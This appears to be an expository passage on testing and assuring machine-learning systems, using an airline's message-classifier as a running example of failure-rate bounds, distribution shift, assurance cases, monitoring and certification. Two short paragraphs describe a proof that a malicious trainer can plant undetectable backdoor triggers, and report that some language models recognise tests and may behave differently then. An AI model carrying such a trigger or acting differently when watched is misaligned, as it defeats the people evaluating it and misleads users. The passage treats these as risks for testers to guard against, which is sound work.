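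Jones and colleagues also calculate the probability that at least one answer is harmful when each request gets a single answer. This probability can be high even if no request is particularly dangerous. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The forecasts have no confidence level, so they can't replace the zero-failure bound in a claim that needs a confidence level. They also depend heavily on the ten highest values, so a different sample of requests may give a different line. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the test and expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but confirming that would require running the requests.

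The airline could try the method on the language model that writes its replies, but not directly on its classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same message. For a classifier, each message's elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, so a pass doesn't show how close the classifier came to failing. The airline could instead use the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label, but it would first have to check that this probability predicts rare failures.

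The method also requires future requests to come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not test it against people who change their requests after seeing the model's answers.

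## What tests show about inputs unlike those tested

The airline's danger model got about 3,000 messages right in a row, which limits its failure rate on messages from the same source. Now suppose the airline buys a ferry company and wants to use the model on ferry passengers' messages. It might argue as follows:

1. The model passes on messages from air passengers.
2. Messages from ferry passengers resemble these in the respects the model relies on.
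3. So the model will pass on messages from ferry passengers.

The test results support only the first premise. The second is harder to support because it concerns the model as well as the messages. Staff can see that both groups write short messages in English about food, crews and delays, but they can't see which words the model responds to. It could have passed all 3,000 tests by responding to "smoke" and "fire", in which case it will probably recognise a report of smoke on a ferry but may miss "Water is coming up through the car deck". It could also have passed them by learning that danger reports usually mention a seat number, in which case it may miss almost every danger report from a ferry.

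### Equal on familiar data, different elsewhere

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for this by training the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting point. They also trained BiT, a larger network pretrained on a huge image collection, on ImageNet 30 times. They tested all the networks on ImageNet-C's corruptions at the highest severity, and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between training runs in percentage points.

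| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNets had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images. Their accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated images, where most scored between roughly 15% and 25%. Accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which network would do best on corrupted ones. Pairs of ResNets classified 16% of ordinary images differently, compared with 51% of ObjectNet images.

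Underspecification explains why some networks were more accurate than others on pixelated images, although nothing in the training data or the held-out set gave a reason to prefer them. It doesn't explain most of the drop in accuracy, which all 50 networks shared. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which a shortcut works so well on the training data that every model trained on them should learn it.

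The same thing happened with models closer to practical use. Ten versions of a model that detects eye disease differed more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample was unlikely to explain the difference. In another experiment, 100 versions of BERT rated how similar two sentences were, and their ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. D'Amour and colleagues then checked whether each version treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

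A stress test therefore gives evidence about the weights tested, not about the training procedure that produced them. If the airline tests its danger model on ferry messages and then retrains it, the new model may do worse on ferry messages even if its results on air passengers' messages are unchanged.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Even a deliberate attempt to reproduce the tested conditions can fail. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures with similar upload dates from the same website, Flickr, and gave online workers similar instructions for selecting images of each category. Classifiers were about 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original. The best classifier's accuracy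 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Recht and colleagues consider a difference between the two sets of images the likeliest cause of the drop. Chance can't explain a drop this large, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. There is also little sign that researchers had tuned their models to the old set's particular images, though they had used that set for almost a decade to choose between models. Such tuning should have made later models gain less on the new set than on the old one, but each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have lowered every model's score on the new set by the same amount.

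They found one such difference in how they had selected the images. Several workers had looked at each candidate picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who chose it as an example of its category. Recht and colleagues made three test sets from the same pool of pictures using different selection rules:

| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the original set |
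|---|---|---|
| Match the original set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had also removed wrongly labelled pictures from all three sets. Changing the rule alone moved average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the least and most accurate convolutional networks published after AlexNet.

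Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that the attempt to match the original frequencies had introduced a bias. This can happen because the votes of about ten workers are noisy, so some unclear pictures score high by luck and a rule based on scores will select them. After remeasuring the frequencies and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop. Anzaku et al. (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, mention another possible explanation, that the two sets differ in how many pictures have more than one reasonable label.

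The correction makes the classifiers look less fragile, but it strengthens the case against the second premise, because a careful team measured a property that mattered and mistakenly believed it had matched the two sets on it.

The bias in a non-random test set is hard to detect. Goldman and Tsotsos show that the error in an accuracy estimate from such a set depends on the correlation between whether an image is included and whether the model gets it right. Nobody can calculate this correlation from the test set alone, because it doesn't contain the excluded images. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of ten.

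### Gains that depend on similarity

Engineers often make image classifiers more robust through data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training images. To keep the test fair, they leave out the alterations that the benchmark uses. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that this precaution is not enough. A network trained on overlapping, slightly shifted copies of images did well on motion blur, which it had never seen, because overlapping copies look blurred. Changing the colours in the training images did not help with motion blur.

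They measured how similar a set of training alterations is to a corruption by running altered images through a network and recording how its internal representation changed. If f(a) is the average change that alteration a causes, and f(c) is the average change from the corruption, the distance is

d = min ‖f(a) − f(c)‖,

where the minimum is over a large sample of the training alterations. It uses the nearest alteration, rather than the average one, because a network can learn from a few relevant examples among many irrelevant ones. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer errors on corruptions that resembled something in their training. The measure worked badly for changes in brightness.

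The researchers then created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary network performed about equally well on the new benchmark and ImageNet-C.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen image edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
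| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (overlaid edited copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 41.0% | 48.3% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian each lowered the error on ImageNet-C by almost nine points. On corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered it by 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian by only 1.1. The dissimilar corruptions were not simply harder, because five robust models that relied mainly on methods other than augmentation did not consistently do worse on them.

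These results support a limited form of the airline's argument, since robustness did carry over to measurably similar corruptions. But a tester can measure that similarity only for a corruption someone has already thought of. TestifAI's predictions have the same limitation because they cover only new combinations of known perturbations. Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping some dissimilar types of corruption for the final test, and the airline could do the same with attacks. Their advice still matters because *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant way to make models robust to corruption.

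Studies of shortcuts have had similar results. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested models that learn sound categories from a few recordings, and their accuracy fell further as the background sounds became more misleading. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two models that process images and text on examples of misleading cues. Training on more kinds of cue improved their performance on unseen kinds, but their accuracy on ordinary images fell.

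Testers also can't assume that a model that passes a difficult test will pass an easier one. Sifakis notes that many tests of self-driving cars rely on this assumption, although simulations have contradicted it. A car that handles a complex junction may fail at a simpler one with fewer vehicles nearby.

### When accuracy rises together

The best evidence for extrapolation is that models which do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. They converted each accuracy to Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line. The line's R² is the share of the variation between models on the unfamiliar data that it explains.

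| Familiar data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet photographs | Recht and colleagues' rebuilt set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

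Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they don't claim that it is the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If σ is 1 and the average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a classifier with a skill of 1 falls from 76% to 64%, and that of a classifier with a skill of 2 falls from 92% to 86%. The better classifier loses less accuracy and stays ahead. This result depends on the model's assumption that an image which is difficult for one classifier is difficult for all of them. If classifiers rely on different cues, a shift can reduce the accuracy of some without affecting others.

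That may be what happened with images of breast tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% accurate on images from the new one. The trend also broke down when Miller and colleagues added certain kinds of random noise to photographs.

These trends are compatible with the finding that accuracy on familiar inputs hardly predicted how D'Amour's networks would do on corrupted images. The models that produced the trends varied widely in accuracy, while D'Amour's 50 ResNets differed by a few tenths of a point. A trend that distinguishes weak models from strong ones can still be useless for choosing between models with nearly equal accuracy.

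Models with higher accuracy on familiar inputs sometimes do worse after a shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this pattern on several datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In such cases, a team that chooses its model by accuracy on familiar inputs will miss the most robust one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can produce this pattern. A model can memorise wrong labels by giving weight to irrelevant features, and it then makes errors when those features change.

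Even a perfect trend doesn't show that a model will pass. The line for the rebuilt ImageNet set is roughly

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so a classifier with 80% on the old set should get about 69% on the new one. If the pass mark is 75%, it passes the first test and fails the second. To find the slope and the offset, Recht and colleagues needed labelled images from the new set. The airline would likewise need labelled ferry messages, and could then measure the danger model's failure rate directly. What the trend supports is a choice between models, since the best of several on air passengers' messages is probably among the best on ferry messages too.

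*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates accuracy on new data without labels, using how often pairs of models agree. The method depends on agreement following nearly the same line as accuracy when results on the new data are plotted against results on the original data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting accuracy after a shift and found that they failed on groups defined by a strong misleading cue but worked much better on groups without one.

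### Language models

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for a language model, because it was trained on so much text that testers often can't tell whether a question is new to it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores reflect a mix of memorised questions, generalisation between similar examples, and reliance on surface wording. Of these, only generalisation is much use as evidence of how a model will handle new inputs.

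Some recent results resemble the trends for images. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's loss on familiar text predicted its loss on unfamiliar data, such as computer code, better than measures of its internal structure did. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) used Claude models to build five sets of tests, then applied them to new tasks and to another company's models. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a difference of 5.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.9). GPT-5.5 scored higher on four of the five sets. This is evidence that tests can rank models under conditions other than those the tests were developed in.

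Other results show how different the new task can be from the old one before the evidence weakens. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that scores on common-sense questions were an uneven predictor of how well models handle meaning that depends on context, after allowing for model size and general ability. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models that did well on established benchmarks struggled with tasks in invented languages. Moving to an invented language is a much larger change than moving from aircraft to ferries, so this result provides little evidence about the airline's case.

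However, a realistic change, such as an airline's system answering customers in a different language, can make earlier test results a poor guide to performance. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark scores with people's rankings of models that answered in Basque. The average score on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the human rankings. The correlation for English benchmarks was positive but not statistically significant, and Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average. An airline that wants to answer customers in Basque should therefore test its system in that language.

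*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that simple correlations between models' scores on different unfamiliar datasets are misleading, because a generally better model tends to do better on all of them. To test whether success on one dataset predicts success on another, the paper subtracts from each score what accuracy on familiar data already predicts, then correlates what remains. Only this second correlation would show that passing one unfamiliar test adds evidence about another.

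### What testing alone cannot rule out

A no-free-lunch theorem shows why drawing conclusions about untested inputs from test results requires an extra assumption. Suppose the airline has three untested ferry messages, and the correct answer to each is either "danger" or "no danger". There are 2³ = 8 possible sets of correct answers. Whatever the model answers, each of its answers is right in four of the eight sets, so averaged over all eight it gets 1.5 out of three right, the same as guessing. Its results on other messages make no difference, because they are compatible with all eight sets. The same calculation works for any number of untested messages.

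The theorem shows that a test result supports a conclusion about untested inputs only if we also assume that some answers to those inputs are more plausible than others. Its average gives equal weight to every possibility, including a world in which "The engine room is on fire" is harmless and "Lovely sunset from the deck" reports a danger. Nobody believes that these possibilities are equally likely, so the theorem doesn't show that models can't generalise.

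The second theoretical limit concerns deliberate sabotage. Suppose the airline buys its danger model from a dishonest supplier who has planted a trigger, or backdoor, that lets the supplier change the model's answer by slightly altering an input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a trigger that no efficient black-box test can detect. A black-box tester can submit inputs and read the outputs but can't examine the weights. Without the trainer's secret key, a tester running an efficient test has only a negligible chance of finding an input on which the original and sabotaged models differ. A test is efficient if its computing time doesn't grow explosively as the cryptographic keys get longer.

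The theorem depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can efficiently forge a secure digital signature. A stronger version, in which even full access to the weights and training data doesn't reveal the trigger, applies only to particular training methods. Neither result shows that anyone has sabotaged a given model, or that testers can't find ordinary faults. The airline's limit on the failure rate would still hold for messages from honest customers, who would almost never hit the trigger by accident. But passing three billion tests would provide no more evidence against such a trigger than passing 3,000, so the airline would need evidence about who trained the model and how.

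The argument also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Researchers have found that some language models can recognise tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, every such test differs from real use in a way that matters, and running more of them won't help. For such a model, the airline should make its tests as similar to ordinary use as possible and check a sample of the replies customers receive.

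### Assumptions that support extrapolation

Testers can still draw conclusions about untested inputs if they make an assumption they have reason to believe. Three kinds of assumption are particularly useful, and each supports a different conclusion.

Smoothness supports conclusions about inputs close to a tested one. Suppose a classifier's score for the correct label exceeds the next highest score by a margin m, and this margin can change by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Then the classifier gives the same answer for every input closer than m/L. If m is 0.6 and L is 0.3, that distance is 2. A robustness certificate proves a conclusion of this kind instead of assuming it. The tester also has to assume that the correct answer stays the same within that distance. Smoothness is little use for the ferry messages, because hardly any of them will be close to a tested message.

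Causal knowledge can support conclusions about inputs very different from those tested. If a change affects only a feature the model never receives, it can't alter the model's answer. For example, the airline could replace every place name with the word "PLACE" before a message reaches the model. Changing "Madrid" to "Dover" then can't affect the answer, even if no test message mentioned Dover. As with any invariance test, the correct answer must not depend on the place name either.

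Even when people know what causes the correct answer, a model can rely on something else. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Some researchers therefore train models on data from several settings and look for relationships that hold in all of them. Such a relationship may still fail in a new setting, so this method also needs an assumption about what stays constant.

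The third assumption limits how much the distribution of inputs can change. The total variation distance d(D, D′) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The model is wrong" is one such event, so its probability can differ by at most that distance. Miller and colleagues state this as a bound on accuracy:

|accuracy on D − accuracy on D′| ≤ d(D, D′).

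Suppose 98% of the combined company's messages still come from the tested distribution and 2% come from ferry passengers. The distance between the old and new distributions is then at most 0.02. The zero-failure bound gives the airline 95% confidence that the danger model's failure rate on the old distribution is below 0.1%, so its failure rate on the combined messages is below

0.1% + 2% = 2.1%.

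This bound holds even if the model gets every ferry message wrong. But the allowance for the shift is 20 times the tested failure rate, so a small shift can remove most of the assurance the airline gained by testing. For ferry messages alone, the distance may be close to 1, and the bound would then allow a failure rate of almost 100%.

The bound also requires a limit on the distance, and the distance is easy to underestimate. The rebuilt ImageNet set was meant to have the same distribution as the original, but accuracy fell by about 12 points, so the distance between the two distributions must have been at least about 0.12, allowing for sampling error. The airline can defend its figure of 2% because it can count the ferry messages, provided that the other 98% of messages haven't changed. To say anything useful about the ferry messages, it has to label a random sample of them.

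## From test results to an assurance claim

The danger model has passed 2,995 tests on air passengers' messages, and the airline must decide whether to rely on it. An assurance case is a written argument for such a decision. When its claim concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) notes that UK regulation requires safety cases for nuclear energy.

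An assurance case has six parts:

- The claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false.
- The conditions of use are the situations that the claim covers.
- The evidence consists of test results, records and other facts that someone can check.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- The assumptions are statements that the argument needs but the evidence does not establish.
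- The doubts, which specialists call defeaters, are findings that would make the airline withdraw the claim.

### An argument for the danger model

Suppose the airline claims that the danger model will mislabel fewer than 1 in 1,000 English messages from air passengers over the next three months. Steps 1 to 7 below support that claim. The airline needs to complete step 8 before it relies on the model.

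| Step | Support | Do tests of the model support it? | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model's answer matched the label on all 2,995 test messages | Test log | Yes | The comparison program skipped some messages |
| 2. The labels are right | A second person relabels a sample | No | The two people disagree |
| 3. The messages are a random, independent sample of last year's | Record of how a program drew them | No | Hundreds of them concern one cancelled flight |
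| 4. Nobody used them to build or choose the model | Access log | No | An engineer had read the errors of an earlier version |
| 5. The failure rate on last year's messages is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence | Calculation from steps 1 to 4 | In part | Any of the doubts above |
| 6. The next three months' messages will resemble last year's | Knowledge of planned changes, and monitoring | No | A strike, or a new web form |
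| 7. The system in service gives the tested model the same kind of text | Version check and integration tests | No | A new app deletes part of each message |
| 8. A failure rate below 1 in 1,000 is low enough | Analysis of the harm that failures cause | No | Most of the failures are missed danger reports |

Tests of the model fully support only the first step. The others depend on records, on tests of the surrounding software, or on judgement.

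Small errors in these steps can matter. The model agreed with every label, so if one label is wrong, the model made the same mistake. In that case, the test contained one failure, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.10% to about 0.16%, which is too high to support the claim.

Step 8 fails as it stands, because a model that never reports a danger could come very close to meeting the limit. The airline therefore needs a second claim, for example that the model misses fewer than 1% of danger reports. A random sample of 299 danger reports with no misses would support that claim.

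The 95% in step 5 also applies only to that step, not to the whole claim. Suppose the airline puts the chance of a serious flaw at no more than 3% for step 2, 2% for step 3, 1% for step 4, 5% for step 6 and 1% for step 7. If it also treats the statistical 5% as a probability of being wrong, which is not strictly correct, the chances add up to at most 17%, so its confidence in the whole claim is at least 83%. More testing can reduce only the statistical 5%, so after a certain point the airline gains more by checking labels or finding out what will change next month.

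### Robustness requirements in AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. The method has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a piece of written argument, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem.

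Robustness enters at the second stage. Hawkins and colleagues insist that the safety requirements for a model always include both performance and robustness, and that they concern outputs which matter for safety. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph, for instance, is less serious than misreading it as 70 mph. Their main example concerns a self-driving car:

1. The system requirement is that, at 50 metres from a crossing, the car identifies pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
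2. Engineers translate this into something measurable about the model's output, such as the size of the box it draws around each pedestrian.
3. Performance requirements follow, such as detecting whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
4. Robustness requirements state what may vary, such as the lighting within a defined range and the person's pose.

Each requirement becomes a separate claim that verification must support with evidence. The requirements also determine what data the engineers collect. If a car will drive at night, the data must include night scenes. AMLAS calls for separate datasets for development, the developers' internal tests, and verification.

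For the airline, the system requirement might be that staff read every danger report within an hour. The performance requirement is then the limit on missed danger reports, and a robustness requirement could apply the same limit to messages with up to three typing errors. In the argument, an invariance test supports the claim about typing errors, which supports the claim about danger reports.

Writing requirements this way exposes gaps, but it does not make every requirement testable. One example in the guidance requires the model to identify a person "irrespective of their pose". No finite set of tests can establish that, so a tester would need a tolerance and either a list of poses or a distribution over them. Hawkins and colleagues also place the system's own safety requirements outside the method and assume they are correct, so step 8 of the airline's case would need a separate justification.

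AMLAS produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency braking system for pedestrians, counts 34 items of safety evidence. AMLAS also deals mainly with models trained once on labelled data, especially classifiers. Zhou notes that such frameworks do not yet address how conversational systems interact and fail, so the airline would have to adapt AMLAS for the language model that writes its replies.

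### From local robustness to system safety

A certificate or search result for one photograph does not show how often a system will fail. Zhao and colleagues say in their safety framework that such local evidence is not enough by itself to justify a claim about a whole system. Dong and colleagues try to connect the two through the model's failure rate. They derive the rate the model must meet from the harm the system could do, and estimate the rate it achieves from robustness results.

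Their main case is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. To work downwards, experts take each flow of data in the vehicle and ask what would happen if it failed in a standard way, such as arriving too late or carrying a wrong value. A wrong value from the object detector could send the vehicle too close to a pipeline. The experts then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to the accident.

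A fault tree for the airline can be very small. Suppose a danger report goes unread only if both the model and a simple keyword search miss it. The airline will accept this for one danger report in 10,000, and the keyword search misses 5% of them. If the two fail independently, the model may miss up to

0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

If they tend to miss the same reports, the limit has to be stricter.

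The fault tree divides up a safety target but doesn't set it, so the figure of one in 10,000 needs another source. Dong and colleagues describe several official principles for setting a target, such as the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, they suggest a comparison with human divers or remote operators, but historical data on the performance of either may not exist.

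Dong and colleagues extend the method of adding up weighted failure rates over small cells of inputs so that it works on images. A network first compresses each image to a few numbers (8 or 16 in their experiments on two public image collections). They use those numbers to estimate how common each kind of image is, then measure robustness around randomly selected images.

They list seven assumptions alongside the calculation, so readers can easily see where to challenge the argument. These include the assumptions that the data represent the inputs the model receives in use, that all inputs in a cell have the same right answer, and that the model does better than guessing in every cell. They acknowledge that the data may not be representative, because engineers often collect equal numbers of each category for training.

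Their results on three artificial datasets, in which each input is a pair of numbers, give some reason for caution:

| Dataset | Error on test data | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the models' robustness on such simple data. But if the test data come from the operational profile, the test error directly estimates the failure rate, and on the sparse dataset it is almost ten times the method's estimate. The method's upper confidence limits are within 0.003 percentage points of its estimates, so they don't explain the difference. One likely cause is the rule for cells with no labelled data, which treats the model's own majority answer as correct. The gap is largest for the sparse dataset, as we would expect if that rule made the method miss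 errors. An airline should not use such an estimate to overrule a worse result from a random sample.

The team's other case, a small ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, shows why an argument needs the failure rate as well as robustness. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate in the underwater case and on the two image collections, but for the ground vehicle it cut the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss of this size can make the system less reliable even though it resists small changes to its input better.

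### Monitoring in use

Step 6 of the airline's argument is about the future, so it needs evidence collected after release. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) divides testing into work on the model alone, on the integrated system, and on the system after release, and finds a lot of research on the first but little on the other two.

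The airline can start with a shadow deployment, which Zhou recommends for high-risk uses. The system runs alongside the existing process, and nobody acts on its answers. Staff would keep reading every message, and the airline would compare their decisions with the model's. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe releasing a system with restrictions and relaxing them as evidence accumulates.

#### Detecting drift

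After that, the airline could label 300 randomly chosen messages each week and investigate whenever the model gets one wrong. The chance of an alarm in any week depends on the true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 300 messages |
|---|---|
| 0.05% (within the limit) | 14% |
| 0.2% (twice the limit) | 45% |
| 1% (ten times the limit) | 95% |

This monitoring would catch a large change within a week or two. Confirming that the rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% could take much longer, because even a model within the limit would trigger about seven alarms a year. Monitoring therefore protects the airline better against a sudden collapse than a slow decline.

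Other signals need no labels. Zhou suggests tracking users' feedback, how often the system refuses requests, and the mix of requests. These signals are easy to collect and may give early warning, but they can't show that a familiar phrase has changed its meaning.

#### Refusing inputs outside the conditions of use

The claim covers only air passengers' messages, so a filter has to send any other messages to staff. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages are out of scope, and the filter catches 90% of them but rejects 5% of in-scope messages. Staff then receive 90 out-of-scope messages and 495 in-scope ones. The model still receives 10 out-of-scope messages among about 9,400, or 0.1%. If it mislabels all 10, those errors alone reach the permitted failure rate.

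These error rates are invented, and real filters may do worse. Riccio and Tonella's automatic validators, which do a similar job, often disagreed with people, though that was on generated images and not in service. The airline has to measure its own filter by having someone read a random sample of both the messages it accepts and those it rejects.

#### Turning failures into tests

When staff find a failure, they can add the message and several variations of it to the regression suite. Zhou proposes doing the same for attacks, with testers searching freely for ways to make the system misbehave and then turning the successful ones into repeatable tests. The airline would run this suite whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the documents the system uses.

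However, the failures that staff notice are a biased sample. If the model wrongly reports a danger, someone reads the message and sees the mistake, but if it misses one, the message may sit in an ordinary queue for days. The airline therefore still needs the weekly random sample to estimate the failure rate.

After a repair, the assurance case needs new evidence, because step 1 describes the old model. Releasing the repair quickly may still be right if the old model has a known, serious fault. The case should then state that the earlier failure rate no longer applies, and the airline could bring back some of the restrictions from the first weeks.

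### What standards and the law require

International standards provide a vocabulary and some methods, but developers still have to choose most of the important numbers. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, from 2020, as guidelines for testing systems that contain AI. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, from 2021, provides methods and processes for evaluating how robust neural networks are, mainly to changes in their inputs. Both are technical reports, which provide information rather than set requirements.

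A 2022 draft of the next part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, comes closer to the idea of conditions of use. It defines a network's domain as the set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment, and ties robustness to that domain. This definition is more useful to a tester than other drafts' demand for performance "under any circumstances", because a developer can list the attributes and test them. The developer still has to decide how far each attribute may vary and how many failures to accept.

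The documents also disagree about how robustness relates to reliability. According to Wang and colleagues, a draft quality model from 2022 treats robustness as one part of reliability, while two other ISO documents treat reliability as one part of robustness. An airline that promises a customer "robustness in line with ISO" should therefore name the document, and preferably the changes and tolerances too. Wang and colleagues think standard certification procedures, or effective benchmarks, are still needed.

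Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 15 does not set a maximum failure rate or a number of tests. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose, so a developer has to justify a level and then show that the system reaches it. An assurance case is well suited to both tasks because it presents the reasons for the chosen level alongside the evidence.

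### Requirements that nobody can list

Some specialists doubt that certification by testing can work for learned components at all. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience with evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. An evaluator checks a list of requirements one at a time. If a supplier claims that a device supports twelve encryption methods, the evaluator tries each one and may find that only nine work.

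Patel argues that a machine learning component does not fit this procedure for three reasons. Its behaviour is a learned function, not a list. A certificate covers one fixed version, but the component's version changes whenever its weights do. People discover its typical failures, such as adversarial examples and the effects of distribution shift, instead of specifying them in advance. It is therefore unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should state, or how an evaluator should test it.

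The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a requirement can specify a rate instead of listing individual messages. For example, an evaluator can use a random sample to check the requirement "misses fewer than 1% of danger reports drawn from this distribution". The second reason also applies to ordinary software. Patel describes how a security update forces operators to choose between the certified version and the repaired one. Retraining makes this choice more frequent, and may change far more of the system's behaviour than a typical update does.

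The third reason is the strongest, because a random sample is almost useless against an attacker who searches for rare failures. The problem is older than machine learning, though learning makes it worse. Patel's examples include a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with a small hole and a paperclip. The Common Criteria already require a search for vulnerabilities, but no prescribed step can guarantee that an evaluator finds an unknown one. Patel argues the point about machine learning briefly and without measurements, so how much worse it makes the problem is still an open question.

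Zhou's framework begins with risks instead of a complete list of requirements. Its six risk categories are factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. Each has its own kinds of test. For privacy, testers plant invented names and record numbers in the documents that the system consults, then try to make the system reveal them. For bias, they change only a person's age or gender in a request and compare the answers. The suite grows as testers and users discover new failures, so Patel's third point is built into the method.

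The framework is therefore a sensible way for the airline to organise its own testing, but a weak basis for a certificate. Zhou acknowledges that searching for attacks cannot guarantee complete coverage, that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations, and that it prescribes no metrics or thresholds. Without these, two companies could follow it and accept very different systems. Zhou does advise organisations to decide in advance which results block a release, and a certifier could set those rules and keep them constant while letting the list of tests grow.

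A certifier would also have to choose the distribution of inputs used to measure any failure rate. Patel explains that the Common Criteria set requirements for a whole category of products so that buyers can compare the products. A certificate for the danger model based on an airline's messages would give a ferry company very little assurance.
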